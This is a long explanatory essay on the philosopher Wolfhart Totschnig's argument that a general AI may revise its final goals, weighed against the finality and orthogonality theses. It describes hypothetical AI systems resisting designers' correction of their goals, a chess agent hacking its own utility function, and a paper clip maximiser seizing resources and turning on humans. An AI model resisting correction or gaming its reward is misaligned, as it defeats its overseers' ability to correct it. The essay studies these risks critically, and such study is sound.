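# Wolfhart Totschnig on superintelligence as a political problem and on AI that revises its goals

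## Who Totschnig is and the argument he opposes

Wolfhart Totschnig is a political philosopher at Universidad Diego Portales in Santiago, Chile, who has written three papers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence. He argues that a general AI, meaning one with a general understanding of the world and of itself, may come to change the goal its makers gave it, and that humanity should therefore prepare to coexist with such an AI rather than count on controlling it. Most of the writers he opposes believe that a rational machine would never change its original goal, so they think a great deal depends on giving it a good one before anyone switches it on.

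### Career and works

Totschnig took a master's degree in musicology and philosophy at the University of Vienna in 2003 and a doctorate in philosophy at Northwestern University in 2012. His dissertation was on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, and specifically on her distinction between the ordinary and the extraordinary: between normality and the event, and between behaviour and action. Much of what he published over the following years extends it. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a 2014 defence of Arendt's council system, in which local councils open to all citizens form the base of government. A 2017 paper deals with natality, her idea that people can begin something new because they were themselves born. Another, from 2019, takes up a puzzle about political action: so many independent people respond to any initiative that nobody can know where it will lead, so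 what guides the person who starts it? Arendt's answer, which Totschnig defends, is principles such as justice and equality. (There is also a 2013 article on the Stoics' theory of causation, which has little to do with any of this.)

In his profile at Universidad Diego Portales, Totschnig lists the political problems of AI as a new line of research, separate from the three directions in which he had extended his dissertation, so the AI papers are probably not best read as Arendt applied to machines. In 2022 he also published one paper on the rival meanings of the word "cyborg" and another on how political and social institutions would change if a treatment stopped human ageing. That August he taught an eleven-session graduate course, *Problemas políticos de la inteligencia artificial* (2022), whose topics included conflicts among humans over who benefits from AI and over how to react to a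 machine as intelligent as they are.

The first of Totschnig's three AI papers, "The problem of superintelligence: political, not technological", appeared online in 2017 and in print in the journal *AI & Society* in 2019. Its title is his thesis about superintelligence, an intelligence that far surpasses human beings in capability. He also sketched an argument that AIs may change their goals, but wrote that he would not try to refute the opposing view formally. In "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020), he developed the argument at length and thought he had formally refuted that view. "War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence" (2025), the most recent of the three, grew out of a 2023 conference paper and deals with a situation in which humanity and an AI could each destroy the other.

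### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can operate without human guidance. A robot on an assembly line does its delicate work reliably because people have prepared its surroundings. A self-driving car has to cope with whatever is on the street, and it chooses when to brake or turn. But its purpose of driving safely and efficiently from one place to another stays the same. Likewise, an autonomous weapon may select its own targets, but it does not decide whether to fight.

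Totschnig points out that philosophers would find this use of the word oddly weak. "Autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Kant used it for the capacity to give oneself the law, which means deciding one's own goal or principle of action. Someone who resolves to devote her life to knowledge or justice exercises this kind of autonomy. Totschnig calls it full autonomy and argues that nobody can rule it out for an artificial agent. His claim is about what is possible in general, and he did not mean that anyone could build such an agent in 2020.

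The dispute is about final goals, the literature's term for what an agent pursues for its own sake. Instrumental goals are only steps towards a final goal. A chess program that wants to win may adopt the instrumental goal of capturing a rook and drop it two moves later, and neither side finds this puzzling. Researchers usually represent a final goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, it weights each outcome's number by its probability and compares the averages for the actions it could take.

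### The finality argument

Totschnig's name for the view he opposes is the finality argument. He finds it in Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is the oldest statement he cites, in the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and in the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal.
2. It judges every action open to it, including the action of changing its goal, by the final goal it has at the time.
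3. If it changes that goal, the goal becomes less likely to be achieved.
4. So a rational agent will never change its final goal.

The argument for the opening premise is that a system without a definite goal would not know what to do. It would either do nothing or act arbitrarily, and neither seems rational. Omohundro, in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), adds an argument from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever becoming better off by its own standards. An AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and in the limit it would behave like an agent with a single consistent utility function. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious about a related claim. He notes that inconsistent beliefs about probabilities do an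 agent little harm if it never meets a clever bookmaker, so there is no strong general reason to remove them all.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the agent judges a change of goal by its present goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make him enjoy committing murder. He would not knowingly swallow it, because he currently prefers that people not die, and his being content afterwards would not be a reason to take it. By the same reasoning, an AI with free access to its own code can rewrite its goals but does not necessarily have a motive to.

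In a made-up example, an AI has the final goal of making paper clips. It expects to make 1,000 of them if it keeps that goal. If it rewrites itself to want staples, it expects to make 5,000 staples and only the 10 paper clips already on the production line. Staples are worth nothing by its current goal, so the AI compares 1,000 paper clips with 10 and keeps that goal, no matter how many staples it expects to make.

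Totschnig also gives a shorter version of the argument. To justify changing its final goal, an agent would need a higher goal that the change served, but by definition no goal ranks above the final goal.

How much of this can anyone prove? Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematical form and found that it holds under two conditions. The agent must foresee what the change will do to its later behaviour, and it must evaluate the future by its current utility function. They call such an agent realistic. At time $t$ it picks the action with the highest expected value of

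$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less, and $u_t$ is the utility function the agent has at the moment of choosing. If $u_{k+1}$, the function the agent will have by the later step, takes the place of $u_t$, the result is what they call a hedonistic agent, and it behaves quite differently. An ignorant agent keeps $u_t$ but leaves out of account that a changed goal will change what it does. With the paper clip numbers:

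| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to staples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1,000 | 10 | Keeps its goal |
| Hedonistic | 1,000 | 5,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 1,000 | 1,000 | Indifferent, so it may switch by accident |

Everitt and colleagues describe a hedonistic chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It uses the bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score, and from then on it has no reason to play good chess. A realistic program would predict that its future self would win fewer games, and would not make the change. They prove that every optimal strategy for a realistic agent uses only actions that are optimal by its first utility function, though the agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The proof shows that an agent preserves its goals if it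 judges the future in a certain way, but it does not show whether an AI that people actually build would judge it that way.

The word "never" in the conclusion is also stronger than what Omohundro and Bostrom wrote. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that *almost* all systems would protect their utility functions, and discussed exceptions. To deter rivals, an agent might add to its utility function a desire for revenge even when revenge harms the agent itself, and let them see the function. It might also delete a part it never expects to need, to save storage. Bostrom says that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, but that other reasons can outweigh it. His exceptions include an agent that adopts keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it, and one that already has the final goal of becoming, say, compassionate. Omohundro (2013),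 in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that a defeated military system would accept new goals that keep part of the old ones if the alternative was destruction. In the paper clip example, if the humans will scrap the AI unless it switches to staples, it switches because it expects 10 paper clips if it does and none if it is scrapped.

These cases are evidence against the claim that an agent would never change its goal, but they give Totschnig's position little support. In each of them, the agent still judges by its present goal, and it changes that goal because doing so serves it. Totschnig has in mind a different kind of change, which comes from learning more about the world.

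Human beings seem to be a counterexample, since people leave a political cause to look after their families, or the other way round. Totschnig reports the standard reply, which is that evolution and upbringing have left people with a jumble of competing impulses, so they never had a truly final goal, and that a properly programmed machine need not share this defect. He thinks the reply is probably right about some people some of the time. Bostrom himself allows that people sometimes willingly change their values, and not merely their beliefs about them. For example, someone who does not much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that an older final value may lie behind the decision, such as wanting to be a person who cares about someone else in that way.

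### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is easily confused with the finality argument, holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. For the same reason, Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that move every fully rational being to act, since an agent could plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

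Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whichever goal one likes.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of goal and intelligence can exist, while the finality argument is about what happens to an agent's goal over time, so either could fail without the other. Suppose an AI starts out wanting paper clips and, after a century of study, wants only to list prime numbers. If it is rational, the finality argument is wrong about it, but orthogonality still holds because the AI was always a clever agent with a strange goal. If orthogonality were instead false because no mind above a certain level of intelligence can be cruel, a kind and very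 intelligent AI would still have reason to protect its kindness, as the finality argument claims. A cruel AI below that level might refuse to become more intelligent, since it would then lose its goal.

Totschnig traces both claims to the assumption that an agent's ultimate goals are entirely separate from its beliefs about the world, and he attacks that assumption. Showing that goals change as an agent learns would be enough to undermine the finality argument. To undermine orthogonality, he would also need to show that these changes rule out some goals for intelligent agents, because an agent whose goals change could still end up with almost any goal.

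### The fear and the hope

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that wants to make as many paper clips as possible. *The Superintelligent Will* also gives the examples of counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks goals like these would be easier to build into an AI than a human-like set of values. They are dangerous because almost any such goal gives the AI reason to acquire matter and energy without limit, as more of both would mean more paper clips. Human beings are made of matter it could use, and they might also try to interfere. The AI could cooperate with people while that yields more paper clips, then turn on them when it no longer does. With advanced enough technology, it could send out self-replicating probes that would take over an expanding sphere of space at some fraction of the speed of light.

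Giving the AI a more limited goal does not obviously help. An AI told to make exactly 32 paper clips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32 and that they met the specification.

The finality argument adds to this story the claim that the AI will not give up its goal as it becomes more intelligent. In the version in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Totschnig takes as his target, the AI improves itself until it far surpasses its makers, still keeps its original goal, and converts the whole universe into paper clips. Most people find it absurd that anything so intelligent could want this. Bostrom expects that reaction and uses it to make the point that an artificial mind need not share human judgments about which goals are sensible.

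The hope rests on the same permanence. If an AI keeps whatever goal it starts with, then one that starts with the goal of serving humanity will go on serving humanity however powerful it becomes. This is why Bostrom and Yudkowsky put so much weight on the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers want. Both stress how hard it is to state a goal like "serve humanity" precisely, and a mistake would be hard to undo. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot resists being altered to care about checkers as well, because it would end up playing less chess. Everitt and colleagues list the same behaviour among the drawbacks of their realistic agents, which will try to stop their designers from correcting a mistake in the first utility function.

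Totschnig argues that if a general AI can revise its final goal, people don't need to worry about a paper clip AI, but they also shouldn't count on a permanently loyal servant.

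## Can learning change what a goal means?

Before making his own case, Totschnig considers two obvious objections to the finality argument and concedes that neither is conclusive. One is that humans change their final goals, so machines should be able to as well. The other is that willingness to reconsider one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence, so it would be strange if a superintelligence lacked it.

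### Human traits and machine traits

The standard reply to the comparison with humans is that people change their goals because their minds are badly organised. Totschnig accepts this for some cases, but he thinks people also do so because they have come to a different view of where value comes from, which is hardly a defect.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark sees possible hints that more intelligent people are more inclined to change their goals in response to new experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer that this projects human traits onto machines, and that an AI may regard what people would call obstinacy as consistency. Müller and Cannon (2021) suspect that people who argue that AI threatens human existence use "intelligence" in two senses. On their reading, these people mean general intelligence when they predict a superintelligence, but only skill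 at choosing how to reach a goal when they say that it could have any goal.

Totschnig agrees that nobody should imagine AI in the image of a human being. But human intelligence is the only general intelligence we know, so it is hard to tell which of its features are peculiarly human. In turn, he accuses his opponents of "maquinamorphizing" AI by imagining a future general AI as a very powerful version of a present-day program, which blindly carries out whatever task it has. A self-driving car can keep a fixed goal because it knows and learns only about road traffic, but a general AI would not be limited in this way.

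Totschnig's description of present-day programs dates from 2020 and fits current ones less well. In an experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a language-model agent had to maximise profit for 15 steps. The experimenters then rewrote its instructions so that it had to minimise emissions for another 10, and in both phases they pressured it to abandon its current goal. How far the agents strayed varied widely between model families. So some of today's systems do not hold rigidly to the goal they are given, but this is weak evidence for Totschnig's view. These agents strayed because of the text in their context, not because they had learned something about the world that changed how they understood the goal.

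Pär Segerdahl, a researcher in Uppsala, wrote about Totschnig's paper on The Ethics Blog in 2022. He likes the criticism of rigidly goal-directed AI but suspects that Totschnig is still projecting a human self-image onto AI. Totschnig pictures future AI as a self-critical human reasoner, while his opponents picture it as being like today's machines. Both sides assume that the task is to find the right image, and Segerdahl wonders whether that task makes sense. His doubt seems fair for the comparison with people who reorient their lives, but it is less of a problem for Totschnig's next argument, which requires only an agent that learns and has a goal about the world.

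### The argument from meaning

Totschnig's first argument against separating an agent's final goal from its beliefs concerns what the goal means:

1. Any statement of a goal uses terms, such as "paper clip" or "humanity".
2. What an agent takes those terms to mean depends on its understanding of the world.
3. If the agent learns from experience, its understanding of the world changes.
4. So its understanding of the goal can change too, even if nobody touches the words.

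Totschnig takes his main example from the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), who asks in *Superintelligence as superethical* what an AI that maximises paper clips would count as a paper clip. It might or might not count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they snap when used, or clips in a simulated world. The most important case for human survival is an object that looks exactly like a paper clip on a desk today but can never hold paper, because the AI has already turned all the paper and all the people into more such objects. If a paper clip has to have some chance of being useful, the AI has a reason to stop well short of converting the planet. Showing the AI a sample and asking for more like it doesn't settle what counts, since somebody still has to say in which respects they should be alike.

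Petersen sees a possible way round this. The programmers might leave out the word "paper clip" and its associations with offices, and instead specify objects of a certain alloy, shape and range of sizes, each within a given tolerance. He says that if such a simple goal were enough for a superintelligence, people would still be in serious trouble.

Totschnig thinks the exception is unnecessary, because technical terms also depend on other terms. Since 1983 the metre has been officially defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. To understand this, one has to know what light, a vacuum and a second are, and their definitions depend on physical theories. If the theories turn out to be wrong or confused, the AI will have to reinterpret the specification or give it up as meaningless. He concludes that "well-defined" in the finality argument can only mean "more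 or less fuzzy".

He compares this with a goal that mentions phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things give off. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had left instructions to make as much "dephlogisticated air" as possible. This was Joseph Priestley's name for oxygen, which he took to be air without phlogiston. Nobody can carry out the instruction as its author understood it, because phlogiston doesn't exist. A modern reader could instead ask what the author would have meant with today's knowledge, which is probably to make oxygen. Totschnig points out that lawyers have long argued over the same choice in interpreting constitutions.

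Both examples also suggest a limit to the argument, which does not show that a term open to revision in principle will be revised much. The instruction about air has a fairly obvious modern equivalent. Each time physicists redefined the metre, they matched the new length to the old one as closely as they could, so paper clip factories did not have to change anything. Totschnig acknowledges that the argument depends on a speculative judgment about how far an AI's understanding would shift, which is partly why he goes on to offer another argument.

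### Ontological crises

Researchers on the other side of the dispute had noticed the problem some years earlier. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology (its model of what exists) and finds that the agent's goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer basic objects.

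His proposal is to translate the goal. Let $U_0$ be the utility function over the states of the old model, and let $\phi(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that state $s$ of the new model corresponds to state $s'$ of the old one. The agent can then evaluate new states by

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

The program picks $\phi$ so that each model can predict the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that the corridor has five. The translation gave a utility of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to every other position, as one would hope.

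But suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third position. In a corridor of four, that is both third from the left and second from the right, so there was no need to specify which was meant. In a corridor of five, these are different positions. By de Blanc's numbers, the fourth position would get a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the method favours "second from the right". That seems reasonable, though nothing in the original goal required it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

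The LessWrong article *ontology identification* gives a harder case, an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the AI discovers nuclear physics, common sense suggests that it should redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. It is then unclear whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons. The article compares this with asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, which share some but not all of a person's mental equipment. An AI could ask its programmers, but it might also have become unsure what a programmer is. The article treats the general problem as unsolved.

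However, an AI need not reinterpret its goal. Suppose it can consider only universes in which atoms are fundamental. According to *ontology identification*, it would explain its quantum experiments by supposing that a gigantic computer made of atoms was simulating them, and it would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe containing that computer. Its utility function would be exactly what the programmers wrote, but its behavior would be hard to predict.

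Tegmark worries that a goal may stop being well defined as an AI learns more about the world. In his example, programmers ask an AI to get as many souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then learns enough about human beings to conclude that there are no souls. He thinks something similar could happen to "maximize the meaningfulness of human life". He expects goals in purely physical terms, such as arrangements of particles or amounts of energy, to stay well defined. Totschnig disagrees even about these, because he thinks there is no unambiguous way to pick out particles, positions and moments.

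In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom himself allows that an AI may go through "ontological crises" and discover that its earlier ways of thinking about value rested on confusions. He still wants its conduct to follow one essentially unchanging final value, which the mature AI would probably understand quite differently from its programmers, though not in a random or hostile way. He says that how to achieve this is an open question.

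Defenders of the finality argument can therefore reply that the AI's goal is still, in name, "serve humanity", and that wording it wisely may give people some control over what the AI does. Totschnig thinks it would not, because nobody can anticipate how a superhuman AI will eventually understand the words. Human beings alone have produced a great variety of worldviews, and the AI's could be stranger than any of them.

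### Is reinterpretation a kind of autonomy?

Totschnig goes further: for all practical purposes, he says, an AI that reinterprets its goal is deciding for itself what the goal will be. This is harder to accept. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses an example of Bostrom's in which an AI's final goal is to realise the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. As the AI learns about that person, its guesses about the contents change, and so does its behaviour, but Bostrom says that only its beliefs about the goal have changed. That seems right, because there is a fact about what the envelope contains and the AI can be wrong about it, so it is discovering its goal rather than choosing it.

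Carbon-14 is a better case for Totschnig, because there may be no fact to discover about whether it belongs to the goal, so the AI has to decide. But that decision is narrow. A judge who applies an old constitution to a new technology has real power, and nobody may be able to predict the ruling, but we don't usually say that the judge wrote the constitution. The argument from meaning gives good reason to doubt that people could predict what an AI would do with its goal, but I would not conclude from it that the AI has full autonomy in the philosophical sense.

 

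Unpredictability differs from autonomy, but Petersen explains why the line between them is blurry. If an AI revises its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason looks like its real final goal, but if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. He calls this Hume's dilemma, and answers that an agent can fill in a vague goal by looking for the version that best fits everything else it believes and wants. This kind of coherence is enough to guide the choice, but he thinks it is too formal to count as a goal itself.

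Engineers face a milder version of the same problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes an agent that changes its priorities because of new military intelligence, which is acceptable, from one that pursues a mistaken reading of its commander's intent. It reports that telling the two apart is still an open problem.

### Does this make a badly specified goal less dangerous?

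Petersen hopes that learning might change what a goal means. An AI working out what its goal means would care about its future selves and its successors, and he argues that there is no sharp boundary between the two for software that can copy itself. It would also see its human designers as predecessors whose intentions bear on its own goal, and it could work out why they wanted paper clips and when they would want no more. Because its designers' goals are connected to other people's, it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which he thinks is close to ethical reasoning. He estimates about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical in this way.

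That number is low for anyone hoping to rely on it, and it is doubtful that an AI would adopt its designers' intentions just because it understood them. It could know that its makers wanted useful paper clips and still count useless ones. It could also settle on a definition that includes clips 20 nanometres long, and then it would have as much reason as before to take over the planet's matter. Petersen later observed that unpredictability is not the real danger, since a paper clip maximiser would have an entirely predictable final goal and be no less deadly.

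So the argument from meaning, taken alone, supports Totschnig's bad news more than his good news. It weakens the prediction that an AI would turn everything into paper clips, because the AI might come to understand the goal in a harmless way. But it also means that a carefully worded, benevolent goal could turn into something harmful. Tegmark starts from much the same premises and reaches the gloomy conclusion that the goals most likely to keep their meaning are physical ones, which an AI could probably achieve better without human beings.

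### Dennis on goals and utility functions

Louise Dennis (2020), then a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* a week after his paper appeared. Dennis also rejects the finality argument, but for different reasons, and thinks that Totschnig conflates utility functions with goals, which programmers need to keep apart. A utility function measures some quantity. A goal in the ordinary sense, such as serving humanity, is more abstract, and somebody has to turn it into a quantity before a machine can maximise it. Bostrom's AI presumably has a rigid, measurable notion of a paper clip. Dennis also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that never questions such a notion, but does not take this as proof that none could exist.

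Not all AI systems maximise something. In AI planning, a goal is usually a state of the world that the system either achieves or doesn't, such as having enough paper clips. In the earlier made-up example, the AI expected 1,000 paper clips if it kept its goal and 10 if it switched to staples. If its goal is only to have at least 10 paper clips, both options achieve it, and the AI has no reason to refuse the switch. Other systems have limited time or memory and take the first action that looks good enough, or prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected utility. Dennis argues that the finality argument begins to fail for such agents. It still applies in some cases, since an AI that needs at least 800 paper clips to meet its goal will reject the switch.

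An agent that does try to maximise utility can still go wrong, because its model of the world is imperfect. A perfect model would have to be as complex as reality. The AI may therefore choose an action that looks best in its model but changes its utility function. To save memory, for instance, it might install a program that also deletes part of its goal. Everitt and colleagues had made foresight a condition of their proof, and Dennis argues that no real agent can fully meet it. This is a good objection to the word "never", and a practical problem for anyone who hopes to control an AI through its goal. But an AI that damages its goal by accident has not given itself a law, so the case gives little support to Totschnig's claim about autonomy.

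Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable utility function. An AI with the fixed, high-level function of serving humanity might take up making paper clips, decide that the world has enough of them and move on to something else. Totschnig would presumably call this weak autonomy, because the high-level function never changes. Dennis thinks many people would call the AI fully autonomous, and sees no settled philosophical definition that would prove them wrong.

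The same question arises about people. Petersen asks whether Ebenezer Scrooge replaced his final goal of hoarding wealth with that of spreading good cheer, or had always wanted happiness and learned what it consisted of. Even if the second description is right, Scrooge may have decided for himself how to live. If so, an agent can be autonomous while its most general goal stays fixed, and Totschnig would not need to refute the finality argument to show that a machine could be autonomous.

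## Would an AI accept the goal it was given?

Totschnig's second argument against separating goals from beliefs concerns an AI that fully understands what its makers asked for. The question is whether it would see any reason to do it. This argument doesn't depend on how far the AI's understanding of a term like "paper clip" might shift, and Totschnig believes it is "incontrovertible".

### The argument from validity

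The argument runs as follows:

1. A general AI understands the world in general, including its own construction and history.
2. So it also understands what goals are. A goal tells an agent to do something, and it gets its authority from a value or principle that it serves.
3. A goal with no value behind it has no authority, and an agent that understands this will treat it as moot.
4. So a general AI will adopt only those goals that the values it recognises support.

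For example, people want paper clips to keep papers together, and they want that because they have records to look after. An AI ordered to fill the universe with paper clips could trace these reasons and notice that they no longer apply once nobody is left who has papers. On Totschnig's account, the AI would then have no reason to go on.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept the first premise, since they also describe the superhuman AIs they imagine as general intelligences. The second is more doubtful, because the dispute is about final goals. If the AI makes paper clips because they are useful to people, then being useful was its final goal, and it can stop making paper clips without contradicting the finality argument. If making paper clips is its final goal, it has no higher value. Totschnig then has to claim that an agent can't keep such a goal once it understands what goals are. But his chain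 of reasons must also end somewhere, and if "help people" needs no further support, it isn't obvious why "make paper clips" does.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors raised the same problem with the mathematician Olle Häggström, who takes the opposite view from Totschnig. Lindenfors asked why a supremely intelligent paper clip maximiser could not recognise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) repeats his answer that an AI that did this never had the goal of maximising paper clips. Its goal was to make paper clips until it found something worthier by some more fundamental measure. He concedes that this is a bit circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that kind. Totschnig's argument is circular in much the same way, because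 his concept of a goal already includes the requirement that some value support it.

### The Humean reply

Totschnig's premises are about whether a goal has authority, but his conclusion is about what the AI will do. An agent can deny that a goal has authority and still pursue it, as someone may decide that collecting beer mats is pointless and still spend every Saturday looking for them. The philosopher David Hume held that reason is the slave of the passions and that no one can derive a passion by reasoning. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) applies this to machines, predicting that an AI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless.

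The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the clearest version in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write excellent ethics papers, without caring about the answers. If it wants only paper clips, learning that they are worthless gives it no motive to change its goal. Dung compares such a goal to the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. The comparison is imperfect, because hunger strikers do refuse food. But they do it for a cause they care about, and an AI with a single desire has no other desire that could override it.

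This reply does not show that a rational agent must keep its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) distinguishes choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. Abandoning the goal therefore does not violate the kind of rationality that concerns only means. This is a problem for the view that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, but it matters less for predicting the behavior of an AI that chooses by counting expected paper clips, since that AI will still prefer 1,000 to 10 when it chooses. The argument also removes only a reason against giving up a goal, and Totschnig needs the AI to have a reason to do so.

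### Four sources of value

Totschnig thinks the goal an AI would adopt in place of its original one depends on what gives values and goals their claim on an agent. This is the problem of the source of normativity, which philosophy has not solved. He distinguishes four main positions on it and claims that on each of them, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal. Summarizing his earlier argument in 2020, he wrote that the AI would find value in the objective world, its own faculty of reason, its evolution or its subjective will.

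On the objectivist position, values are part of the world, so an AI might discover them as it learns about everything else. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) describes one way this could happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, whatever its other goals, so superintelligences would try to understand the universe and might discover a God or a cosmic purpose. That knowledge might reliably change what any rational agent wants.

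Häggström says objective values would have this effect only if an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and knowing it compels such an agent to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but accepts that if it holds, most of his reasoning about stable goals fails.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has a reason or motive to do it. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism, so the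 real share is probably lower.

He also argues that internalism would not make a superintelligence safe, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. An internalist can accept that an AI might declare killing wrong and then turn everyone into paper clips, and conclude only that the declaration was not a sincere moral judgment.

In the Kantian view, the moral law comes from reason itself, so an AI could find it without discovering any moral facts in the world. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, describe Kant as holding that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, and Hume as denying this. If Kant was right, Totschnig's conclusion follows for any AI that has reason in Kant's sense, but not for one that is merely very good at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by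 intelligence.

It is less clear why the evolutionary position would lead to a change of goal. The nearest thing an AI has to an evolutionary history is presumably the process by which people designed and trained it. If its values come from that process, an AI that studies its history may well find the goal its makers selected it for, and so a reason to keep that goal. Or it may find that training rewarded something else, such as pleasing the people who graded it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports Totschnig's more general claim by rejecting any absolute separation between intelligence and values as highly unrealistic. Classical decision theory assumes this separation by treating what an agent knows and what it prefers as independent variables. But even if knowledge and values develop together, a mature mind might keep the values it developed with.

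The subjectivist position seems to count against Totschnig. If an agent's own will makes something valuable for it, an AI that wants paper clips already has all the justification it needs. He could answer that the goal expresses its makers' will rather than its own, but then the AI would need a will of its own to judge by, and without one it could only pick a new goal arbitrarily. On Dennis's reading, Totschnig also considers that a superintelligence might deduce that values are arbitrary. That conclusion would give it no more reason to switch to making staples than to keep making paper clips.

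So an AI would have to abandon its original goal only if Kant was right about reason or Häggström's tall order is met. On the other two positions, it could either keep the goal or change it.

### Müller and Cannon on stepping back

Müller and Cannon also expect a general intelligence to reflect on its goals. In their reconstruction, the usual argument that AI poses a danger of human extinction has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first premise is true only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, and the second only if it means merely instrumental intelligence. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, they conclude, because no single meaning of the word makes both premises true.

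Müller and Cannon's main example is Omohundro's chess computer. To become dangerous, it has to think beyond the board and realise that it needs electricity, or that killing its opponents would be a safe way to win. They ask why a machine that can widen its view this far would stop before asking whether its goal is worth pursuing. They also imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. They find it arbitrary to suppose, as the usual story does, that this program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.

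Häggström replies that the program could entertain both thoughts, but considering a claim is different from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go" for this program, then keeping a promise isn't better when the number of wins is the same, and the program is intelligent enough to see that. All the thoughts that make it dangerous serve its goal, so the line between them and the thought about promises isn't arbitrary. He admits that "better" might have an objective meaning that doesn't depend on the program's goal, but then his tall order applies again.

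This is a good answer for an AI that judges everything by an explicit utility function, but it is less convincing for a mind that picks up its motives while learning about the world. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, draws on evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to what matters ethically and learning to respond to other features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove an AI's ethical responsiveness without damaging its general intelligence.

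Dung answers that Railton's suggestion concerns the ability to reason about morality, not the motive to act on it. But if "responding" includes being moved to act, the suggestion is about motives too. It is also about what learning tends to produce. That matters more for estimating the danger than the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

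Müller and Cannon still think that a highly capable AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

### Values that designers build in

In all of Totschnig's accounts, the AI acquires its values by itself. Dennis finds it unclear whether Totschnig thinks this is essential. If designers could state their values accurately and build them in permanently, an AI might be both fully autonomous and friendly. It could adopt and drop goals freely within the limits of those values.

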